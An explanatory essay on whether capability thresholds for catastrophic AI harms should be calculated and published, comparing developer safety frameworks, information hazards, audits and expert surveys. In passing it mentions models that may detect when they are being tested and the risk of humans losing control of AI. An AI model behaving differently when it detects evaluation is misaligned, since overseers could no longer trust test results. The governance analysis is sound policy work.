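# Whether capability thresholds for catastrophic AI harms should be calculated and published

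## What a capability threshold is and what publishing one reveals

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or government calls for extra safeguards or a halt, because a model that reaches it could help cause a catastrophe. Developers are mainly concerned about biological attacks, large cyberattacks, and a runaway acceleration of AI research itself. Companies that build the most advanced models, known as frontier models, publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also set out what the company will do once a model reaches one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the principle of its original policy as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help create dangerous biological weapons, the company should protect it more strictly against misuse and theft.

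Anthropic published that policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, frontier developers promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. California and the European Union now expect large developers to publish frameworks, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has the director of the US National Security Agency set a cyber threshold.

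People still disagree about whether to estimate these thresholds in numbers, so that a given ability corresponds to a given amount of expected harm. They also disagree about whether to publish the estimates, the reasoning behind them and the relevant test results.

### Compute, capability, risk and uplift

Developers and regulators use several kinds of threshold that are easy to confuse. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the industry safety body Frontier Model Forum, sorts them by what they measure.

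A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models were trained mainly on biological sequence data. For cyber risks, a rule could require every model above 10^26 operations to take a hacking test before release. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds such a threshold. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms let developers build risky systems with less of it, and some very large models have only benign abilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

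Capability thresholds describe what a model can do. In biology, the threshold might be the ability to give clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen. In cyber, it might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found them in nine of twelve published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes them as levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require new, robust mitigations.

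A risk threshold limits harm, measured by its probability and severity together, regardless of what the model can do. Aviation regulators set one when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. To use invented figures, a biological risk threshold might allow no model to add more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an epidemic that kills a million people, and a cyber risk threshold might allow no release to add more than $1 billion a year to expected losses from attacks. A risk threshold is the most direct way to state what society will tolerate, but it is also the hardest to apply to AI because nobody has the decades of failure data that aviation regulators have.

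Capability thresholds and risk thresholds are connected by uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools and sources available to them. If 5 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 15 in 100 can do it with a model, the uplift is 10 in 100. In cyber, a criminal group that could carry out 10 intrusions a month by hand and 200 with a model would have an uplift of 190 intrusions a month.

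Any figure for uplift depends on the baseline it is measured against. OpenAI compares its biological threshold with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind compares its misuse thresholds with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic compares one of its two weapons thresholds with the best models of 2023. The advantage of a baseline fixed in the past is that the measured uplift does not shrink because last year's models are already on the market. Developers can still take current models into account at a later stage. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards, which makes the release easier to justify without changing the threshold.

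### What developers already publish

The wording below comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026). OpenAI's version is the oldest of the three, but the company was still judging new models by its levels in August 2026.

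OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. When it introduced version 2, OpenAI explained that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and defines each as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Anthropic labels its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

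| Threshold | Biology | Cyber | Harm in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives anyone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
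| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention | Finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal alone | The same |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
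| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No threshold | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitutes for scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team can develop and deploy a novel weapon | No threshold | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The most obvious gap is in the cyber column. Anthropic once listed cyber operations as an area that might need a threshold, but put off defining one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the three companies, points out that Anthropic dropped the category altogether in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Anthropic still tests for cyber capability, but it has not promised that a particular result will lead to particular safeguards.

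Coverage of other domains is also uneven. Google DeepMind includes nuclear and radiological weapons in the same threshold as biological ones. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons and treats them as a subject for research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives as a reason that outsiders cannot fully study the development of nuclear weapons without classified information. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside the *Preparedness Framework*.

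Even where two companies cover the same domain, they define their thresholds differently. For cyberattacks, OpenAI describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind describes a consequence, additional expected harm. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a single model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, although both companies seem worried about roughly the same attacks. Google DeepMind also doesn't quantify "severe", or the "significant but not severe" harm covered by the lower tier for weapons that it added in version 3.1.

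The existing numbers deserve some suspicion. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the *Preparedness Framework* remains its foundation. The two documents describe capabilities in nearly identical terms but define severe harm differently. In the newer document, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars, so the money figures differ at least a hundredfold.

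It is hard to see how one calculation could yield both pairings. A model that helps a novice kill thousands could presumably help one kill 51, but so could a weaker model. The lower level of harm should therefore have a lower capability threshold. OpenAI says the older framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk, which explains the two harm figures but not why the capability wording stayed the same. OpenAI probably chose its capability levels by expert judgement rather than calculating them from either figure.

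OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds most exactly for the automation of AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's test is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In its example, if "effective" scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at the doubled rate. A company can check for these changes by measuring its own progress and without using data on weapons, neither of which is true for biology and cyber.

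### Four things to publish or withhold

"Publishing a threshold" can mean disclosing any of four things:

- the level of harm that the developer or government calls intolerable;
- the capability said to bring that harm about;
- the derivation, meaning the threat model, data and arithmetic that connect the capability to the harm;
- how close a given model is to the threshold.

A threat model here describes who could cause a harm, the steps they would take, and which step currently holds them back. The expected harm is usually calculated as the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success.

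Developers already treat the four differently. They all publish capabilities, and some publish a level of harm. Derivations, where they exist, mostly stay inside the company. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues call the companies' thresholds ad hoc, "with limited justification".

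Anthropic also offers an example of tiered disclosure, in which the public, trusted experts and the responsible parties each receive a different amount of detail. For CB-2, the public gets the wording of the threshold, while policymakers are to receive the most concerning specific pathways to a novel weapon and recommendations for detecting them early.

Companies differ most in what they disclose about how close a model is to a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and cited transparency with the public as its reason for the announcement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* adds that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had paused any work on Astra that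 didn't meet its stricter security requirements. Google DeepMind promises less disclosure. It aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it may consider telling other organisations. A Substack review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes much of the update but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

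A developer can also publish its conclusion but withhold the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, drew on private data from Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The safety report for its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, put that model below the threshold and called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible,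 since one concerns a single model and the other the company's trajectory, but a reader who had seen only one of them would have misunderstood where Anthropic stood.

### What each reader could learn

The standard terms for arguing against publication come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of its categories matter for thresholds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprints of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details; Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when publication points people towards a danger that they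 could have discovered but would otherwise have ignored. Bostrom reasons that an attacker must search countless ways of doing harm for the effective ones, and that visible alarm among experts shortens this search.

Publishing the level of intolerable harm carries very little of this risk. An attacker who reads that OpenAI worries about thousands of deaths learns nothing about how to cause them. At most, the attacker might guess that a smaller attack would meet weaker safeguards, though OpenAI says that its safety measures also address harms below that level. The figure is more useful to other readers. Hospitals and utilities learn what size of disaster developers expect them to be ready for. A regulator can compare the figure with the law and object that it is too high, a judgment that depends on values as much as on science. A rival developer learns whether its own standard is stricter than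 its competitors', and may relax it if so.

Publishing the capability gives an attacker a hint about where the obstacles lie. Anthropic's wording for CB-2, for instance, identifies scarce human expertise as the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. This is an attention hazard, and perhaps an idea hazard, but a modest one at this level of generality. Withdrawing wording that has been public for months or years would do little to reduce it. Defenders can act on the same hint. A software company that expects automated discovery of vulnerabilities, for example, has reason to fix its own faster. The wording also gives regulators a standard to test against, though it isn't enough to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold while the developer relies on proprietary tests. Rival developers can borrow it, as OpenAI did when it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria for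 choosing which capabilities to track.

Most of the difficulty in publishing a threshold comes from its derivation. A good derivation ranks the pathways to a catastrophe, estimates the chance of failure at each step and shows where a model helps most. An attacker could use it to choose which routes to try and which obstacles to remove first. In biology, it could combine all three hazards: data hazards from protocols and test results, an idea hazard from an overlooked pathway, and an attention hazard from the ranking. Defenders would want the same ranking to decide which step to block. Regulators need the derivation because the threshold alone doesn't let them check how far it would move if an assumption changed. A rival can adopt a comparable threshold without doing its own analysis, and may also learn technical secrets if the derivation includes internal measurements.

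A regulator might need only ranges for each step, while a vaccine developer may need to know the pathway but not the probabilities. A company could therefore publish only part of a derivation, although removing the dangerous parts may also remove the parts that a critic would most want to check.

News of how close a model is to a threshold helps attackers choose a target. A criminal group learns which model's safeguards are worth trying to defeat, and a foreign intelligence service learns which company's model weights (the files that contain the trained model) are worth stealing. This can matter even if the announcement contains no technical information. Defenders gain time if they hear before the release. Regulators learn when to step in and whether a company is keeping its promises. Rivals gain competitive intelligence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, used that last point to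 defend the redactions in METR's work, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder for others to check, but argued that full detail was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He was writing about AI research, where the people who could misuse the information are other developers. His argument does not automatically apply to biology or cyber, where the worry is criminals, terrorists and hostile states.

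### Three positions

People who take part in this debate hold one of three broad positions, with many variations:

- **Calculate and publish.** Developers or public bodies should estimate thresholds in numbers and release the estimates, the reasoning and the relevant test results, so that others can correct them and prepare.
- **Calculate but restrict.** The estimates are worth making, but the derivations and the most sensitive results should go only to a small group of trusted experts, officials and defenders.
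- **Do not rely on a calculated line.** The numbers are too uncertain to decide when a model becomes dangerous, so safeguards should not wait for a model to cross one.

The third position differs from the other two on whether the calculation can be trusted. If the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, a figure could create false confidence, whether it is published or kept secret among a few people. Supporters of calculation reply that developers already set thresholds by judgement, and that a rough estimate with stated assumptions is easier to correct than a phrase such as "severe scale".

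People who accept that thresholds should be calculated still disagree about whether publishing them helps attackers, and how much compared with defenders. The answer depends on the domain and on which of the four things is published. An attacker gains much more from a ranked list of biological pathways than from a figure for how many deaths would be intolerable.

They also disagree about whether outsiders can check a developer's safety claims without publication. When a company makes an inability claim, saying its model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, someone has to be able to test it. Supporters of restriction would give that job to auditors with private access, as METR had at Anthropic. Supporters of publication answer that the public then has to trust the auditor as well as the company, and that in METR's case the company under review decided what to redact.

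## The case for calculating thresholds and publishing them

Supporters of calculating and publishing thresholds want outsiders to see how much risk a developer is accepting, early enough to object. Not all of their reasons support doing both. Some are reasons for a developer to calculate its thresholds and have little to do with publishing them, while others are reasons to publish test results even if nobody has calculated a threshold.

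### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

A developer that releases a powerful model accepts some risk, whether or not anyone has put a figure on it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that the figure should come first. The three researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend working in this order:

1. Choose a risk threshold, which caps the probability and severity of harm.
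2. Build a threat model that traces how a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the cap without extra safeguards, and work out which safeguards would bring it back down. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold.
4. Test new models against the capability threshold, and rely mainly on those tests when deciding whether to go ahead.

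Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer decides an AI model may add at most $100 million a year to losses from ransomware attacks on hospitals. In its threat model, 50 criminal groups each attempt one attack a year, and each successful attack costs $20 million. If every attempt succeeded, the losses would be $1 billion, so the AI model can raise the groups' chance of success by at most 10 percentage points without exceeding the cap. The developer then has to find out which capabilities would raise it that much. With 500 groups instead of 50, the permitted increase falls to one percentage point.

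A calculation like this lets a developer compare its thresholds across domains. If they have no common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, the developer may accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Choosing the cap early also removes the temptation to decide that the estimated risk is acceptable because an expensive model is already finished. Calculation could loosen thresholds as well as tighten them. Koessler and colleagues say companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

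Regulators in other industries already use thresholds like these. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. These precedents show that regulators can set numerical limits for rare disasters, but not which limits to choose. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

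Koessler and colleagues largely accept the obvious objection that nobody can estimate the risk from AI well enough to compare it with a cap. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on likely attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might calculate that its capability threshold allows too much risk and still keep the threshold, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

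That concession weakens the argument, because the calculation hardly restrains a company that may set its own estimate aside when no outsider knows what the estimate was. A cap also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own, that companies bring in outside assessors, and that separate assessors estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea for a weapon to its release. An assessor who sees only one stage has less opportunity to steer the total. All of these remedies require the company to show its working to somebody, but a regulator could inspect it privately, so the case for publishing it needs other reasons.

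### Holding developers to their promises

An auditor cannot easily tell whether a company has broken a promise to act when its model gives "material uplift". Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 10 in 100 for novices who attempt a dangerous procedure. The company can call that material or immaterial, and the auditor has no basis for disagreeing. If the company had promised to act at an uplift of 8 in 100, the auditor could use the trial result to determine whether it was required to act, subject to statistical uncertainty.

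In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much companies' existing frameworks commit them to. They turned risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve companies' frameworks on each, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored how the companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored their governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

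Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI came second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. None published probability or severity scores for its threat models.

The overall percentages need careful reading because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark and scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A company could therefore score well with clearly worded thresholds that are far too high. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers a wider range of evidence, gives Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives it 21%. The team discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy,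 which the company has since rewritten. The finding about undefined risk tolerance is more reliable than the rankings because readers can check it against the frameworks' wording.

When a company publishes specific thresholds, outsiders can question changes to them. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, released in August, no longer contained the thresholds. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of the results, but anyone with both versions can ask the company why it did. That would be impossible if the draft had said only that xAI would respond to "significant" cyber capability. Similarly, outsiders could spot the hundredfold gap between OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm because the company had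 published both.

Specific promises expose the company that makes them to legal risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might well prefer "severe" to a number. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. That fairly describes the purpose of frameworks, but companies still have a reason to avoid numbers. As long as publishing numbers is voluntary, the companies that publish the most take on the most legal risk, so supporters of publication probably need a legal requirement to overcome this incentive.

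Accountability does not always require the public to see everything, either. Stelling and colleagues accept that outside auditors can hold a company to account even where its public commitments are loose. An auditor with a private copy of the threshold could judge the invented trial above as well as a journalist could, and probably better. But if only auditors saw the threshold, the public could not compare it from year to year or notice when a company had quietly relaxed it.

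### Comparing one developer with another

Supporters of common thresholds worry that competition will push companies towards the most permissive threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that a model can reach one company's cyber threshold and not another's. In that situation, a company that delays a release to add safeguards may lose customers to a rival that releases straight away. Without a shared measure, the first company cannot show that its rival is taking a greater risk, and its own managers will wonder whether the delay was necessary.

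The choice of baseline can make this worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include the risk from their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies do measure risk relative to competitors, and fear this could weaken standards across the industry.

Suppose three companies each promise that a release will add no more than 5 percentage points to attackers' chance of success, compared with the models already on the market. The first company's model raises the chance from 10% to 15%, the second's to 20% and the third's to 25%. Every company has kept its promise, but the chance has risen by 15 points. The total increase would be clear if all three had published their figures against the same fixed baseline.

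Publication can also embarrass a company into doing better. Once a competitor has made a commitment, a company cannot easily claim that it is impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company which adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median and well above the best company today. They add that closing this gap depends partly on competition and regulatory pressure.

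Publishing thresholds can also lead companies to loosen them. A developer that learns its main competitor will tolerate ten times as much risk may conclude that it has been needlessly strict. The argument for publication is therefore strongest when combined with a minimum standard that every company must meet.

Readers also need to know the assumptions behind companies' thresholds to compare them usefully. If one company assumes 50 groups of attackers and another assumes 500, their capability thresholds could differ enormously even if their limits on expected harm are the same. The coordination argument therefore supports releasing at least part of the derivation, which is the most hazardous part of a threshold to publish. It does not clearly support releasing that information to everyone. If the only aim is to stop developers from undercutting one another, it might be enough for them to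 compare assumptions through a regulator or an industry body.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no say in a company's decisions. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. It compares AI with food and medicines, where independent institutions decide how much risk to tolerate.

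Newman and colleagues' main example is Google's March 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Google announced that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the critical capability level within months. Newman and colleagues welcome the announcement but call it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. Publication does not give other people the power to make these decisions, but it lets them find out that a decision is coming, which they must know before they can demand a part in it.

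The same five authors, who worked together at the University of California, Berkeley, had already proposed a method in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). They advise developers and governments to compare a model's effect with an appropriate base case, estimate how likely and how severe the possible harms are, and use this to identify which combinations of likelihood and severity are intolerable. They want groups including academics, companies, civil society and governments to deliberate over the thresholds together.

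They also recommend a margin of safety, which means setting the threshold below the level at which danger is thought to begin. For example, if the best estimate is that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, a developer might set the threshold at 40%. The margin allows for mistakes in estimating the risk and for safeguards that work less well than planned. Raman and colleagues aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

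Margins are a sensible answer to moderate uncertainty but are less helpful when the uncertainty is extreme. Raman and colleagues concede that for rare or novel catastrophes, estimates may give a very broad range of plausible values and no clear threshold. A margin wide enough to cover the whole range could restrict many harmless models, while a narrower one would require someone to judge how much of the range to ignore. Publishing the margin would at least let the people at risk see that judgement.

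Wider participation may also make the calculation harder. Raman and colleagues published a first draft in November 2024 that covered only malicious uses of AI. After workshops, written feedback and new policy proposals, they widened the definition of intolerable risk to include inequality and unwelcome changes in values and social norms. This probably reflects the range of public concerns better than malicious uses alone. But unlike deaths and dollars, unwelcome changes in social norms have no obvious unit of measurement, so the team recommends qualitative assessments alongside the numbers.

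Experts broadly agree that companies should not set thresholds alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), although many skipped some questions.

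| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should have a justification | 1.42 |
| Thresholds should be harmonised internationally | 1.14 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Companies should disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold | 0.81 |
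| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents favoured outside scrutiny much more strongly than calculation. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the highest share of neutral answers for any statement. Opinion was evenly balanced, with a mean of zero, on a strict rule against releasing a model above a risk threshold. The main reason was that current risk estimates are unreliable, which is also why Koessler and her co-authors would not let such estimates determine decisions.

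Respondents more strongly supported companies notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.16) than companies telling the public when a model exceeds any threshold (0.81). Private-sector respondents supported notifying a public body less strongly than everyone else did (0.50 compared with 1.33). They were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), which the other respondents mildly supported (0.70).

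The survey is limited as evidence for this position because Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. The survey is also not fully independent of the proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, since Jonas Schuett is an author of both. The 45 participants in a parallel public consultation recommended the paper with that proposal more often than any other resource.

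Experts surveyed about who should provide input on thresholds gave academic and research institutions a score of 1.43 and the general public 0.66, the lowest of any group. Some participants cautioned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That concern is much stronger for technical questions, such as which laboratory step holds back an attacker, than for questions about acceptable harm. People can debate how many deaths would be too many, or whether a benefit to medicine justifies a small added chance of an epidemic, without seeing a threat model. Legitimacy is therefore a strong reason to publish the level of harm, but a weaker reason to publish the full derivation.

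### Time to prepare

Hospitals, software companies and governments cannot prepare for AI abilities they don't know about. OpenAI gave them some notice in August 2026 by warning about Astra before its release. Safety researchers have debated since at least 2023 how much more to disclose, particularly whether evaluators should publish their tests, detailed results and descriptions of what models do well and badly.

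Supporters admit that such information can speed up AI development. It may attract investors who had underestimated the technology, and it shows developers which weaknesses to fix. They think the benefits are larger, mainly because officials, outside scientists and the public learn far more from a published result than developers, who work with the models every day and already have a good sense of what they can do. Better information can also change policy quickly, whereas an industry that already spends heavily on growth will gain less from each additional investor.

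Developers can also benefit from this knowledge. A company that underestimates what its model can do will probably guard the model's weights too weakly, since the case for guarding them depends on what a thief could do with the model. It may also design a safety test on the false assumption that the model cannot detect when it is being tested.

Another argument is that publication might speed up progress now but slow it down later, when each extra month would be more useful because far more people would be working on safety with the systems that actually pose the danger. If developers overlook easy ways to make models more useful, someone may find them all at once later, when the underlying models are more powerful, and cause a sudden jump in ability. Finding these improvements earlier would make the change more gradual and leave fewer for later.

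Critics reasonably reply that the argument about timing assumes the next jump in ability will be survivable, and that anyone who thinks catastrophe could come soon has little reason to trade time now for time later. They also point out that evaluators may stumble on a large improvement while trying to get the best performance out of a model. Supporters need to decide in advance what they would withhold in that case, because the decision will be harder once the results are ready to publish.

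Another reply is that the danger of a test depends on what would have happened without it. If hobbyists are about to connect a model to the internet and tell it to cause havoc, an evaluator who first tries the same thing under controlled conditions adds very little risk. An evaluator who builds a much better version that nobody else would have attempted may add considerable risk. It is often hard to know in advance which case applies.

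If evaluators publish rankings of models by their ability to do dangerous things, developers may compete for the top place to advertise how capable their models are. Evaluators can reduce this temptation by reporting only how many models completed each task, or the best performance by any model. Governments would still learn what AI can do, but nobody could tell from such a report which company's model was closest to a threshold. People need that information to hold a particular developer to its promises.

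Secrecy also poses risks for safety work. Researchers who avoid discussing what models can do may fall behind developers who discuss it freely, and then be unprepared for a new kind of system. This is a reason to share results at least among people who work on safety, though not necessarily with everyone.

How well the case for preparation applies to capability thresholds depends on the kind of harm. Its supporters were thinking mainly about humans losing control of AI, where the main risk of publication is that other developers move faster. Those developers already know a lot, so they gain relatively little. In biology and cyber, the reader to worry about is a criminal or terrorist outside the industry, who may know as little about current models as the officials publication is meant to inform. Defenders who read the same report can at least start fixing vulnerable software straight away,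 but a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders may take much longer, and an attacker could use the information in the meantime.

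## The case for restricting thresholds to a trusted few

People who want to restrict access to thresholds accept most of the reasons for calculating them, and want someone outside the company to check the arithmetic. But they would give the derivation only to people who need it for their work, such as auditors, government biosecurity officials, companies that make synthetic DNA and security teams at power companies.

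Some would also withhold the threshold itself, or the tests behind it. In August 2026, Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models, although it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics point out that the US has no secret methods of approving medicines or testing cars. Semafor's columnist was less worried, partly because early knowledge of what models can do could help the government with cyber defence and offence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because a criminal might well use a list of the hacking tasks that defeat current defences, while hardly anyone could use a crash-test report to attack other drivers.

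The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments have already agreed to a version of this in principle. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and they are still supposed to share more detailed information with trusted actors, such as their home governments. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that a company might tell the public that it considers its security good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which security level it has reached and what steps it has taken. Belfield also sees substantial benefits in publishing a model's expected capability and whether it will approach a risk threshold, which is compatible with keeping the details secret.

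### What an attacker could learn

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a derivation divides a biological attack into five stages, and that a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 2% chance of completing the fifth. The novice's overall chance of success is 1 in 800. Becoming certain to complete one of the easier stages would only double that chance, while raising the chance of completing the hardest stage to 50% would increase it 25-fold, to 1 in 32. A novice who has not read the derivation may waste months on one of the easier stages.

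Anterola and colleagues have published a method that depends on estimates of this kind. They say that a key input is still missing for biology: expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage. Their published work therefore cannot yet rank the stages reliably, and whoever produces the missing estimates will have to decide whether to publish the result.

The ranking is so sensitive because the danger of each piece of a harmful project depends on which other pieces an attacker already has. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) reason in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that one piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous because it removes the most difficulty. That piece may be the practical skill needed to make a technique work, rather than an experimental result. They add that information can substitute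 for other resources, so it is especially dangerous when it replaces whatever the attacker lacks.

A published danger level gives attackers information about a tool they could use, rather than a method of attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) states that most of the models tested exceeded a threshold for biological knowledge and had insufficient safeguards against misuse. Someone who had assumed that AI models refuse dangerous questions might read this and try one. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues give two precedents: al-Qaeda began a bioweapons programme because of US alarm about bioterrorism, and Japan concluded that bioweapons must be useful because countries had renounced them in the Geneva protocols.

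Determined attackers may already know all this, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the information from everyone else. Lewis and colleagues think the value of secrecy depends on who the attackers are. Publishing something easy to discover does little harm if the attackers are few and highly skilled, because they already know it or soon will. But if they are numerous and unskilled, most of them may never make even an easy discovery on their own.

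Developers' thresholds cover both novices and well-resourced teams. The novices in Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology might gain a lot from a derivation. The well-resourced teams in CB-2 are more likely to find the main obstacle themselves, though they would do much more harm if they succeeded. An attacker with a capable, poorly guarded model might also be able to ask it which stage is hardest. If so, withholding the derivation would achieve little unless the developer also guarded the model.

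### Keeping a test useful

Besides keeping information from attackers, secrecy can help prevent people from manipulating evaluations. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) keeps the details of its methodology confidential for this reason, though it still aims to publish a selection of its work.

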